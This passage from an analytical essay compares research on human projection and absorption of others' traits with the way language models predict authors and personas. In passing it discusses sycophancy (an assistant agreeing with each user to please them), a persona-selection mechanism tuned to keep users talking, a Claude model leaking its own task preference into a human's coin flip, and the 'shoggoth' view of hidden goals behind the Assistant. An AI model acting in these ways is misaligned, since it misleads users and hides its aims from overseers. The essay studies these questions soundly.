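Most researchers who used photographs and partners compared groups of people, so they couldn't track changes in one person's view of herself. Meyer and colleagues tracked these changes in eight experiments. Each participant rated herself, then rated someone she imagined on the same items, then rated herself again.

The first experiment used 42 remembered events. Each participant named a friend she considered similar to herself, then judged how this friend would feel in 14 of the events and how "the average American" would feel in another 14. She imagined nobody in the other 14. Participants gave all their ratings on a slider without numbers, which made it harder to repeat an earlier answer from memory.

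For each event, the researchers measured the gap between the participant's rating of the target and each of her two self-ratings. If the second gap was smaller, her self-rating had moved toward her rating of the person she imagined. Meyer and colleagues call this shift simulation-induced malleability.

### How projection might lead to absorption

The proposed explanation draws on memory research suggesting that recalling something can leave it open to revision. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recalled a list of words, then saw a second list, and later mixed words from the second list into the first. Eyewitnesses make similar mistakes. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which people watch a car drive through a red light, then hear someone mention "the yellow light",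 and later tend to remember it as yellow.

While Anna uses the memory of her breakup to understand Claire, that memory may be open to revision in the same way, so some of Claire's toughness could become part of it. On this account, projection can lead to absorption, because the more Anna draws on her own experience to understand Claire, the more of that experience can change.

There was good reason to doubt that thinking about Claire for a few minutes would change people's knowledge of themselves. Psychologists have found that people remember information about themselves especially well, and that they have more trouble unlearning associations with themselves than associations with their friends. This suggests that self-knowledge is hard to change.

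### Movement toward friends, strangers and a skyscraper

The table shows the average gaps in four of the experiments.

| Items rated | Target | Gap before | Gap after | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories (185 people) | Similar friend | 11.34 | 9.34 | 2.00 |
| | Average American | 22.89 | 21.97 | 0.92 |
| Personality traits (180 people) | Similar friend | 15.78 | 13.85 | 1.93 |
| | Walter Cronkite, a television newsreader | 19.33 | 18.21 | 1.12 |
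| Physical traits (201 people) | Similar friend | 21.73 | 19.52 | 2.21 |
| | Empire State Building | 34.92 | 33.98 | 0.94 |
| Memories (401 people) | Dissimilar person they liked | 14.01 | 12.30 | 1.71 |
| | Dissimilar person they disliked | 20.10 | 19.16 | 0.94 |

Self-ratings moved toward the target in every row, and in each experiment they moved significantly further toward the friend or liked person than toward the other target. The proposed mechanism predicts this difference, because people draw on themselves more when they think about someone similar. The changes were small, and even for friends the gap between self and target shrank by only 10% to 18%.

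The last experiment in the table was supposed to separate liking from similarity. Meyer and colleagues asked participants to pick two people unlike themselves, one they liked and one they disliked. But participants still felt much more similar to the person they liked (54 on a 100-point scale, versus 16 for the person they disliked), so either liking or similarity could explain the difference.

The result for the Empire State Building is harder to explain by projection. Participants rated how well words such as "clean" and "symmetrical" described themselves and the building, but few people would use their own appearance to judge whether a skyscraper is symmetrical. Meyer and colleagues suggest that participants still had themselves in mind because they had just finished rating themselves. If so, self-ratings can shift even when people don't project themselves onto the target.

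In another experiment, 177 participants described themselves in their own words instead of using a slider. They wrote paragraphs about four memories, such as a rejection, then about a friend or the average American in similar situations, and then about their own memories again. Software scored how similar in meaning two paragraphs were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between participants' paragraphs about themselves and those about the other person rose from .16 for the first set of self-descriptions to .18 for the second. This is weaker evidence of a changed self-concept, because participants who had just described a friend's rejection may have reused phrases when describing their own, even if they remembered it exactly as before.

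### Delayed ratings and related traits

A shift that lasts only a few minutes might just reflect what participants happen to be thinking about. People have many beliefs about themselves, and different ones come to mind at work and at home. Psychologists call the beliefs active at a given moment the working self-concept. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues reasoned that if imagining a friend changed only the working self-concept, the effect should disappear after a day or two of normal life.

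Meyer and colleagues had already tried a one-day delay twice. In the first attempt, 310 people completed the first session but only 136 came back, and their average gap narrowed from 13.71 to 12.99. For the second attempt, with 256 people, the text reports another significant narrowing, but the published averages show the gap widening from 11.63 to 12.27, presumably because of a misprint.

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues repeated the memory experiment with different delays. With no delay, the gap narrowed by 1.72 points, from 12.65 to 10.93 (184 people). It narrowed by 0.65 points after 24 hours (152 people) and by 0.30 after 48 hours (373 people). The 48-hour result was just significant overall (p = .038), but not for the friend or the average American alone. The evidence that the shift lasts a day is reasonable, but it is thin for two days.

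Part of the decline may come from ordinary day-to-day variation in people's answers. This variation tends to widen the gap, so it could partly hide a lasting shift.

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues also tested whether a shift on one trait spreads to others. In one experiment, 185 people rated themselves on traits such as "kind", then rated a friend on some of the same words and on synonyms of others, such as "compassionate". The gap narrowed by about 1.5 points for both repeated words and synonyms. In another experiment, 172 people fluent in English and Spanish rated themselves in one language and a friend partly in the other, such as themselves on "beautiful" and the friend on "hermoso". The gap narrowed by 2.4 points for translated words and 2.1 for words in the same language.

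The most useful of these experiments included a control comparison, where no effect was expected. Its 199 participants rated themselves on a trait, such as "funny", and then rated a friend on either a related word, such as "witty", or an unrelated physical trait, such as "clean-shaven". Self-ratings moved about 1.4 points toward the friend's ratings on related words, while the gap for unrelated words barely changed, from 36.25 to 36.22. The shift therefore depended on the meaning of the words and wasn't just a drift toward whatever part of the slider participants had used for the friend.

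Rubin-McGregor and colleagues suggest that such shifts could accumulate because people often think about others. They also wonder whether imagining a role model could give students some of the benefits of meeting one. But if only 0.3 points of a shift remain on a 100-point scale after two days, Anna would have to think about the same person often for the shifts to add up, and thinking about people with opposite traits would shift her in opposite directions.

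### Does the shift depend on using self-knowledge?

The friend's advantage over other targets is the main evidence that self-knowledge matters, but it has not been consistent. Meyer and colleagues did not find it in either of their 24-hour experiments or in the one that used written descriptions. They argue that participants rated the two targets too similarly in those experiments for a difference to appear. But the difference in how close participants felt to their friend and to the average American was about the same in the first 24-hour experiment (80 against 49) as in the original experiment (81 against 50).

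When Rubin-McGregor and colleagues repeated the original experiment, self-ratings moved toward the friend by 1.69 points and toward the average American by 1.74. They suggest that their participants, most of whom lived outside the United States, may have felt more similar to the average American than Americans do. Their data don't support this, since participants rated their similarity to the average American at 34 out of 100, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

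Schneider and colleagues tested the role of self-knowledge more thoroughly in four studies. In two of them, people again changed more after imagining similar others. In another, the changes spread to related traits. Older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine other people, changed less in the last study.

All of these manipulations were indirect. People usually like similar others more, and older adults may simply have more settled views of themselves. Still, it would be a coincidence if age and similarity both affected the shift in the direction the theory predicts for unrelated reasons.

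### Projecting a change that has already happened

A narrowing gap shows that self-ratings changed, but not that the target changed them. Anna's view of herself could change first, and she could then project the new view onto Claire, as may have happened with the students who watched Tom. Meyer and colleagues and Rubin-McGregor and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so what follows is an inference from their designs, not a published criticism.

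Suppose Anna rates her own embarrassment at 60 but, after thinking about it for a few more minutes, would rate it at 66. She then gives Claire a 70, assuming that Claire would feel slightly worse than she did. When Anna rates herself again, she says 66. The gap between her ratings of herself and Claire has fallen from 10 to 4, although she has absorbed nothing from Claire.

Anna's view of herself could also have moved in the other direction, or moved after she rated Claire instead of before. The table shows all four cases, assuming she always rates Claire 4 points above her current view of herself.

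| When Anna's view changes | First self-rating | Claire | Second self-rating | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she rates Claire | 60 | 70 | 66 | 10 | 4 |
| Before she rates Claire | 60 | 58 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| After she rates Claire | 60 | 64 | 66 | 4 | 2 |
| After she rates Claire | 60 | 64 | 54 | 4 | 10 |

When the change comes before the rating of Claire, the average gap falls from 6 to 4. When it comes after, the average gap rises from 4 to 6. These effects cancel out if Anna's view of herself changes at a steady rate and she rates Claire halfway between the two self-ratings.

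More generally, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be Anna's two self-ratings, and let $u$ be the rating she would give herself at the moment she judges Claire. If she rates Claire at $u + d$, and her own view is as likely to rise as to fall, the average squared gaps are

$$d^2 + E[(u - s_1)^2] \ \text{ before} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d^2 + E[(u - s_2)^2] \ \text{ after}$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The gap therefore narrows whenever Anna's view while judging Claire is closer to her second self-rating than to her first. This could easily happen if her first answer is hasty and she then settles on a more considered one.

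People can revise their self-descriptions without thinking about anyone else. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development* (Küchler, 2025) reports an experiment in which 231 adults compared themselves either with other people or with their own past. Their explicit self-ratings of extraversion and emotional stability changed in both cases.

### How well drift fits the results

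In Meyer and colleagues' first experiment, participants' memories changed by an average of 4.00 points when they had imagined the friend in the situation and 2.97 points when they had not. Drift in their views alone can't explain this difference, because it should have changed their memories by the same amount in both cases.

Drift remains a possible explanation for targets who were less similar. Memories paired with the average American changed by 2.90 points, about the same as unpaired ones. In the personality experiment, traits paired with Cronkite changed by 3.79 points, significantly less than the 4.66 for unpaired traits. Imagining these targets produced no extra change, although it may have steered changes that would have happened anyway. Meyer and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much people's ratings changed overall and how far they moved toward the dissimilar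 target. This counts somewhat against drift, which predicts more movement toward the target in people whose ratings changed more.

The researchers then stopped including unpaired items because they thought these items added little. That was unfortunate, because unpaired items are the only direct check on how much self-ratings change when participants imagine nobody. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues left 14 memories unpaired in their first experiment but did not report in their results how much those memories changed.

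A modified version of the drift explanation can explain the extra change with friends. Imagining Claire's breakup may lead Anna to think more carefully about her own. She realizes that it was worse than she first said, revises her answer from 60 to 66, and then gives Claire a 70. Thinking about Claire prompts the revision, but Anna doesn't absorb any of Claire's traits. Anna would recall more of her own experience when imagining someone similar, so this explanation also predicts larger changes with friends and with anything else that activates self-knowledge. It fits the findings of Schneider and colleagues about as well as absorption does.

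In the experiment with supplied answers, self-ratings moved only toward the answers participants had worked out themselves. This is good evidence against simple anchoring, in which any number attached to the target would pull later self-ratings toward it. But it does not rule out the possibility that participants projected a revised view of themselves onto the stranger. The supplied answers depended on participants' first self-ratings, so they could not reflect any later change in how participants saw themselves, while participants' own guesses could. Projection should therefore also narrow the gap only for the answers participants worked out.

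Random changes in self-ratings can explain why the average gap between those ratings and the supplied answers grew. Such changes widen the gap on average only if they are larger than the original gap. Suppose Anna first rates herself 60 and the experimenters supply 70 as the stranger's answer. If her second self-rating is 6 points higher or lower, the gap becomes 4 or 16, and the average is still 10. If it is 12 points higher or lower, the gap becomes 2 or 22, and the average rises to 12.

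The delayed experiments count against steady drift. Participants rated the target soon after rating themselves, then waited a day or two before rating themselves again. If their self-ratings had drifted steadily, most of the change would have come after they rated the target, and the gap should have widened, but it narrowed. The results would still fit if participants reconsidered their self-ratings during the first session and the change lasted.

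The experiments on related words don't separate the two explanations. If Anna decides that she is kinder than she first said, she may project this onto Claire when she rates how compassionate Claire is, but she has no reason to do so when she rates Claire on an unrelated word such as "clean-shaven".

The Empire State Building is as much a problem for this explanation as for the original one, because Anna is unlikely to project her own cleanliness onto a skyscraper. She might, however, change what she means by "clean". If she adopts a stricter meaning after her first self-rating and applies it to both the building and herself, both ratings will fall. This is speculative, but unpaired items wouldn't reveal it, because her standards would change for those words too.

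### Lessons from experiments on choice

A similar problem arose in free-choice experiments, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For about fifty years, researchers took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, give the example of someone who ranks a toaster seventh and a hairdryer ninth, then chooses the hairdryer. The choice suggests she already liked the hairdryer more than her first ranking indicated, so we should expect her to rank it higher next time. Like Anna's rating of Claire, the choice between the two rankings contains information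 about the person's own view, so it helps predict her later answers without causing them.

Chen and Risen proposed a control group whose members rate everything twice before choosing, so their choice can't influence their ratings. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, report that these control groups still showed the expected pattern. When they combined four results from studies with suitable controls, choosing still had an effect, but it was 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 reported in an earlier meta-analysis.

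The flaw applies only partly here. Free-choice researchers usually pick pairs of items based on participants' first ratings, so errors in those ratings affect which items they study. Meyer and colleagues assigned memories to targets without looking at the first ratings. Selinger and Tapp prove that if researchers choose the two objects in advance, and people's rankings vary in the same way on both occasions, the average false shift is zero, because swapping the two rankings would reverse the shift without changing how likely either ranking is. By the same reasoning, ordinary inconsistency in Anna's self-ratings would not narrow the gap.

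But a false shift can return if the judgment between the two rankings makes people think harder. Selinger and Tapp simulated people who ranked carelessly at first, then more carefully because they had stopped to choose. With moderate differences in care, the false shift averaged 0.14 ranks in a design without a control group and 0.01 in Chen and Risen's design. In the extreme case, where the first ranking was random and the later one perfect, both designs produced a false shift of more than five ranks.

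A similar control for Meyer and colleagues' experiments would have some participants rate themselves twice before imagining the friend. If the second self-rating were already closer than the first to the friend's rating, imagining the friend could not be the cause. But steady drift in the ratings would narrow the gap in this group, because the second self-rating would be closer in time to the rating of the friend, whereas in the original order drift tends to cancel out. The control would also miss any effect of people reconsidering their own experience when they imagine the friend, because both self-ratings would already be done.

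Rubin-McGregor and colleagues propose a different test, in which some participants skip the first self-rating. They expect the shift to disappear if people have to think about themselves first. The test would help show what triggers the shift, but without a first self-rating, the researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't imagine anyone.

As of late 2026, no independent laboratory seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the effect, and Tamir is an author of all three papers on it. Myers had earlier used a different design and found that students who imagined a researcher's feelings did not, on average, move significantly toward the researcher. The narrowing has appeared in many samples, so an experiment that can identify its cause is the more pressing need.

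In one free-choice experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, participants thought they were choosing between vacation destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the researchers had shown them only meaningless strings of letters. The choices couldn't have reflected participants' preferences, yet participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen.

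To apply this idea to perspective-taking, researchers could randomly assign the target's character. After rating themselves, half the participants would read about a stranger who is thick-skinned, and the other half about one who is easily hurt. All participants would imagine how the stranger would feel in a series of situations, then rate themselves again. Drift and reconsideration might change the self-ratings in both groups, but neither would explain why people rated themselves as tougher after imagining a tough stranger and more sensitive after imagining a sensitive one.

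## Theory: what projection and absorption would mean in a predictor of many authors

A language model in effect predicts what the many authors of its training text will say next. Those predictions could involve projection or absorption only if the model has something that could stand in for Anna's self.

### Predicting the next word

Given the words "The Earth revolves around the", a good model assigns a high probability to "sun" and low probabilities to unrelated words. The example comes from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), which describes the task as estimating the probability of every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words, but whole words will do here. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the word that the author actually wrote. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its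 output, to reduce a score called the loss. The loss for one word is

$$-\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word. A model that gave it a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. At a probability of 1/2 the loss is 1 bit, and at 1/20 it is about 4.3 bits, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

The identity of the author matters because people write differently. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as if some process had first drawn a hidden context and then drawn words to suit it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a similar idea to explain how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples. If the hidden context is the author, the ideal prediction is

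$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{next word} \mid a, \text{text})$$

This weights the probability that each possible author $a$ would write the word next by the probability that $a$ wrote the text so far. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) shows that no other predictor has a lower average loss in a simplified case where each document has one of a fixed number of topics.

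Suppose half of all documents come from author A and half from author B. A writes "favour" with probability .9 and "colour" with probability .95. B writes "favour" with probability .1 and "colour" with probability .05. Otherwise both use the American spelling, and neither author's choice for one word affects the choice for the other. Before any text appears, the probability of "colour" is .5. After "favour", the weight on A is

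$$\frac{.5 \times .9}{.5 \times .9 + .5 \times .1} = .9$$

and the probability of "colour" becomes

$$.9 \times .95 + .1 \times .05 = .86$$

The table compares this predictor with some others. It gives the average loss on the second word, over documents by both authors.

| Predictor | "colour" after "favour" | "colour" after "favor" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows who the author is | .95 for A, .05 for B | .95 for A, .05 for B | 0.29 |
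| Averages over both authors | .86 | .14 | 0.58 |
| Uses only the likelier author | .95 | .05 | 0.67 |
| Ignores the text | .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Always answers as A would | .95 | .95 | 2.20 |

Even a predictor given the author's identity loses 0.29 bits, because neither author spells consistently. The averaging predictor loses another 0.30 bits because the author's identity is uncertain. Using only the likelier author is slightly worse than averaging, although *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that language models do something like this instead.

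*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system that minimizes this loss on text from mixed sources has to adapt to the source as it reads, whatever its architecture. One of the paper's examples is a source that produces text about either Harry Potter or Willy Wonka, where the earlier words help the system tell which.

The formula describes the ideal output, which a network could in principle produce without representing authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network would represent them, using an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling their authors. Partway through a new article,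 the network's internal activity was enough to identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. The network's own articles contradicted each other, as the encyclopedia's articles did.

### A prediction with no self in it

When Anna projects, she uses her own reaction as evidence about Claire's. The formula contains only the authors' habits and the text so far. Since the predictor isn't one of the authors, the formula doesn't include any reaction of its own.

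A predictor could still have a fixed set of habits and attribute them to every author. If those habits were A's, the loss would be nearly four times that of averaging (last row of the table), so training would push the parameters away from this solution.

This pressure is much weaker when the "self" is typical. If nine documents in ten came from A, a model that always answered as A would have a loss of 0.67 bits, compared with 0.45 for the ideal predictor. Training therefore penalizes projection mainly where authors differ from the self being projected. Some projection could survive on subjects where nearly everyone agrees, though it would do little harm there.

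Cagnetta and Christensen also work out the best prediction for a source that never appeared in training. With only two possible words, it is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, the same formula that gave the justified size of the false consensus effect. In that case the single known answer belonged to the person guessing, whereas here $k$ counts earlier choices by the author being predicted. An author who has used the British spelling three times out of three gets a probability of 4/5 of using it the next time.

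The predictor's treatment of "favour" looks more like stereotyping, because it infers one spelling from another by way of the kind of person who tends to use both. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so a plausible continuation has to draw on what else someone who does would probably believe.

Inferences like these can be correct on average and still wrong about an individual. When B happens to write "favour", the ideal predictor gives "colour" a probability of .86, although B's true probability is .05. The averages also describe text rather than people, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that the training text includes novels and screenplays as well as biographies and interviews. A model's prediction for a surgeon may partly reflect how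 scriptwriters think surgeons talk.

More text should weaken the stereotype. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, the weight on any wrong source shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, and the length needed to identify the right source grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A million candidates would take about twice as much text as a thousand. Someone unlike any of the training authors is harder to predict, because the predictor has to estimate each habit from scratch. A network that Cagnetta and Christensen trained on only 32 topics did worse on unfamiliar topics than it would have by giving every word the same probability, which is what we would expect if it treated them as topics from its training.

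Real networks also fall short of the ideal, and one might take the shortcut of starting from a general-purpose answer and correcting it for each author, much as people seem to start from their own view and stop adjusting too soon. But the general-purpose answer would presumably be close to the average author's, so it would be less like a person's own view than like the default that Karniol thinks people apply to both themselves and others. Predictions that lean the same way for very different people are therefore not enough to show that a model is projecting.

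### Adjusting to an author and training on one

The network's parameters don't change while the weight on A rises from .5 to .9. (Parameters are also called "weights", but they are not the weights on authors.) Only the network's temporary internal activity changes, so the weight on A starts again at .5 in a new document. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this in-context learning with in-weights learning, which changes the parameters.

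The mechanism that Meyer and colleagues proposed for people, in which recalling a memory can change it, has no direct counterpart in a model. Predicting A's writing, however often, doesn't change the model's parameters unless someone later trains it on the results.

Within one text, the character can still change a great deal. Bigelow and colleagues describe the odds that a text comes from a persona $c$, such as a narcissist, as

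$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \log \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid \text{not } c)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far. Say the narcissist starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each answer in the text is twice as likely to come from a narcissist as from anyone else. After five such answers the probability is only 3%, but after ten it is 51% and after fifteen 97%. A reader of the transcript might well think that the model had absorbed a new personality. The next conversation would begin at 1 in 1,000 again.

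Training on an author does change the parameters, but this needn't be absorption either. Suppose a model has a default persona, the character it shows when nobody asks it to play another. This persona writes "colour" with probability .30. The model predicts that A will write it with probability .90, while the true figure is .95. Further training could have several effects:

| | Prediction for A | Default persona |
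|---|---|---|
| Before further training | .90 | .30 |
| After learning about A | .95 | .30 |
| After absorbing A's habit | .90 | .50 |
| After projecting onto A | .70 | .30 |

These possibilities are separate, and the same training could produce more than one. Learning improves the prediction for A without changing the persona.

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, has no obvious entry for the last column. If further training raised A's share of documents from a half to three-quarters, the probability of "colour" at the start of a document would rise from .50 to .725. This rise may reflect only A's larger share of the text, so it would not show that the model itself had moved toward A.

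### Simulators, personas and hidden goals

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace the view of language models as simulators to the writer Janus, in 2022, and to Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, the model can produce any number of characters that appear to have beliefs and goals, but it is not one of them and has no beliefs or goals itself. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer improvising a part as the scene goes on, except that there is no performer behind the part. Andreas similarly argues that when a model learns from people who disagree, we should expect to find beliefs only in the authors it represents, not in the model as a whole.

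If that is right, the model should neither project nor absorb, since both require a self. Its errors should come from misjudging the author, and training on new authors should change which characters it produces and how well. If the model consistently leaned toward one character's opinions across unrelated authors, more than the training text explains, that would count against the view. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and most people use models that developers have trained further to act as assistants.

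In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also say that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many personas. They add that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values, as it does for a character in a novel, even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the underlying network.

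This view leaves room for absorption. Marks and colleagues suggest that training works like evidence about the Assistant. If training rewards a reply, the model becomes more likely to portray the Assistant as a character who would give that reply and who has that character's other traits. Goldstein and Cialdini similarly propose that people learn what they are like partly from what they do. Context should matter too, and Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. A model should therefore be able to learn to voice a villain in a clearly labeled story without the Assistant becoming villainous.

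The persona view also allows something like projection, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage, where the Assistant's traits show up in text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, a Claude model continued a human's message about a coin flip and strongly favored the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, whereas the base model was close to even. This isn't quite projection in the sense used here, because the model didn't attribute the Assistant's preferences to the human.

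Some people suspect that the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe this as the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled creature in a friendly mask. They also consider a milder possibility, in which a simple mechanism for choosing between personas could learn to pick whichever one keeps users talking, so that its choices would serve a goal that no persona has.

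Training can produce goals without any human character to copy, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that even pure predictors face the problem of inner alignment, which is ensuring that a system ends up with the goal its training was meant to instill. But it argues that this problem is easier for predictors than for any other known kind of system, because prediction is such a simple goal.

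A network with its own goals would have a self of sorts, but it wouldn't necessarily project that self onto authors. If its goals were strange, assuming that authors shared them would produce very poor predictions. If it did distort its predictions, it would more likely do so to serve its goals, as an actor might change Hamlet's lines to promote a cause of his own. The view that the network has its own goals doesn't predict absorption through role-play either, because an actor can play Hamlet for years and still want the same things. Further training could change the network's goals directly, but the reward would cause that change, and the result needn't resemble anyone the network had imitated.

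For base models, I find the simulator view most plausible, because nothing in next-word prediction seems to require more than the formula. The persona view fits assistants better, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. They expect that much heavier training after the prediction stage could give goals outside any persona more opportunity to develop.

### Does predicting a goal require having it?

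To predict a chess master's next move, a model has to work out which moves are good, but it need not adopt the master's goal of winning. The next game in the training text may be between beginners, where the best prediction may be a blunder. A model that always favored winning moves would predict that game badly.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he has wanted the same job for years. A base model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict this, the model had to represent their conflicting goals. If representing a goal meant sharing it, the model would have had to want both of them to get the job.

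Prediction may require working out what would serve a goal, but this is different from having the goal. We could say a model has a goal when the goal affects its output even in texts where nobody holds it. The coin flip is suspicious by this standard, because the human who supposedly reported the result had shown no preference between the tasks.

Base training gives a model little reason to acquire such a goal. The text it predicts is already written, so it can't lower its loss by changing what comes next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores what the model itself produces, so the ability to plan on behalf of thousands of characters could become useful for pursuing a single goal. Marks and colleagues describe persona simulation as a kind of "meta-agency" that later training can repurpose. A model can predict goal-directed people without sharing their goals, but learning to do so may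 give it much of the ability it would need to pursue a goal.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

When Anna imagines Claire's breakup, she can draw on a breakup of her own, and any change in how she remembers her own is a change in her. A language model has processed many descriptions of breakups but has never been through one. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) makes the related point that people play different roles at work and at home, but we assume a stable person is behind them all, which we can't assume of a language model.

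It isn't clear what we should compare with Anna. Beckmann and Butlin consider the model as a whole, the hardware, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive parts of one conversation may run on machines in different states. They find the model running in a single conversation more promising, because it carries detailed internal information forward from earlier words to later ones. They also take seriously two views that identify the individual with a persona, one within a single conversation and the other across many.

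What counts as absorption depends on what we take the individual to be. If the individual exists only within a conversation, a persona that drifts toward narcissism over fifteen answers may have changed as much as that individual can. If the individual is the whole model, the drift hasn't changed it, because only altering the parameters would.

A model also has no fixed self-rating for researchers to record at the start. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer every question consistently without having picked one. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Asking a model how warm or embarrassed it is may work the same way, so a single answer is only one sample from a range of possible answers, and that range may depend on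 how the question is worded.

In another respect, models are easier to study than people, because researchers can start the same model from the same point as often as they like, with and without asking it to imagine someone, and compare the answers. Nobody can return Anna to the state she was in before she thought about Claire, which is why drift in her self-ratings was so hard to rule out.

People may also project or absorb for social reasons, such as wanting to get along with someone. Next-word prediction doesn't involve pleasing anyone or protecting a relationship. Training a model as an assistant introduces a similar incentive, because it rewards answers that people prefer, and people may prefer to hear their own opinions. An assistant that agrees with each user in turn could just be predicting what each would like to hear, even though it may appear to be absorbing their views.

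## Experiments in which language models predict people

When a trained assistant misjudges people, its mistakes could lean toward the answers its default persona gives, which would suggest projection. They could also lean toward an exaggerated picture of each person's group, which would suggest stereotyping. Most researchers have tested for only one of these patterns, and the best-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024.

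### Telling a model what it chose

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) looked for a false consensus effect in four models between February and June 2024. Each model played 40 different undergraduates and was given four stories that Ross and colleagues had written for human participants. In one story, a class has to vote on whether students write their term papers alone or in teams of three.

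When the models could choose freely, they nearly always made the same choice. GPT-4, for example, voted to write alone when playing each of the 40 students. So Choi and colleagues instead told the model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher a model's estimate for an option was when it was told it had chosen that option.

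| | Term paper | Supermarket | Traffic ticket | Space program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| People in 1977 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |

The justified gap is close to zero for a model that has read about thousands of people. But the prompts asked the models to play students, and real students' estimates differed by about 19 points on average, so a good imitation of a student would also show a gap.

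The prompt assigned the model its choice. When Mixtral was free to choose while playing each of 40 students, it declined to sign the form in the supermarket story every time. Yet it estimated that 76% of people would sign when told that it had signed, and 36% when told that it had refused. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice, the gap in the supermarket story reversed in all four models. The estimates seem to have depended on the prompt rather than on any view the model already had.

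### Expecting people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The second option has the higher expected value, $6, but many people would take the $5.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at .94 with the rule of always picking the option with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only .48.

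GPT-4o's prediction that people maximize expected value is projection only if GPT-4o also chooses that way. If it chose safe bets but predicted that everyone else would maximize, it would be wrong about people but not projecting. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o make the choices as a stand-in for a participant. Its choices correlated .90 with the expected-value rule, so it chose much as it predicted people would.

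That still doesn't show that GPT-4o's own choices produced its predictions. Calculating the expected value is an obvious first step in both choosing and predicting. When GPT-4o predicted people's choices without reasoning first, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell to .28, so the calculation may matter more than any settled preference.

GPT-4o may also have learned the common human mistake of assuming that others choose rationally, when people often don't. In a second task, people and models judged how strongly someone's choices suggested that they liked a particular candy, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at .97.

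Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people actually do. Ames's proposal would explain this difference, since people are more like the assistant than monkeys are, but so would a stereotype of people as rational and monkeys as impulsive.

Research since then has mostly examined models' own choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like people on questions of preference, while advanced large models often give rational answers on questions of belief. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering choose more rationally than those that don't. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models' choices are consistent with maximizing utility, but the mechanisms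 behind them differ from people's. On some tasks, then, newer models still have tendencies of their own that they could project onto people, but these results don't show whether they do.

### Knowledge a character shouldn't have

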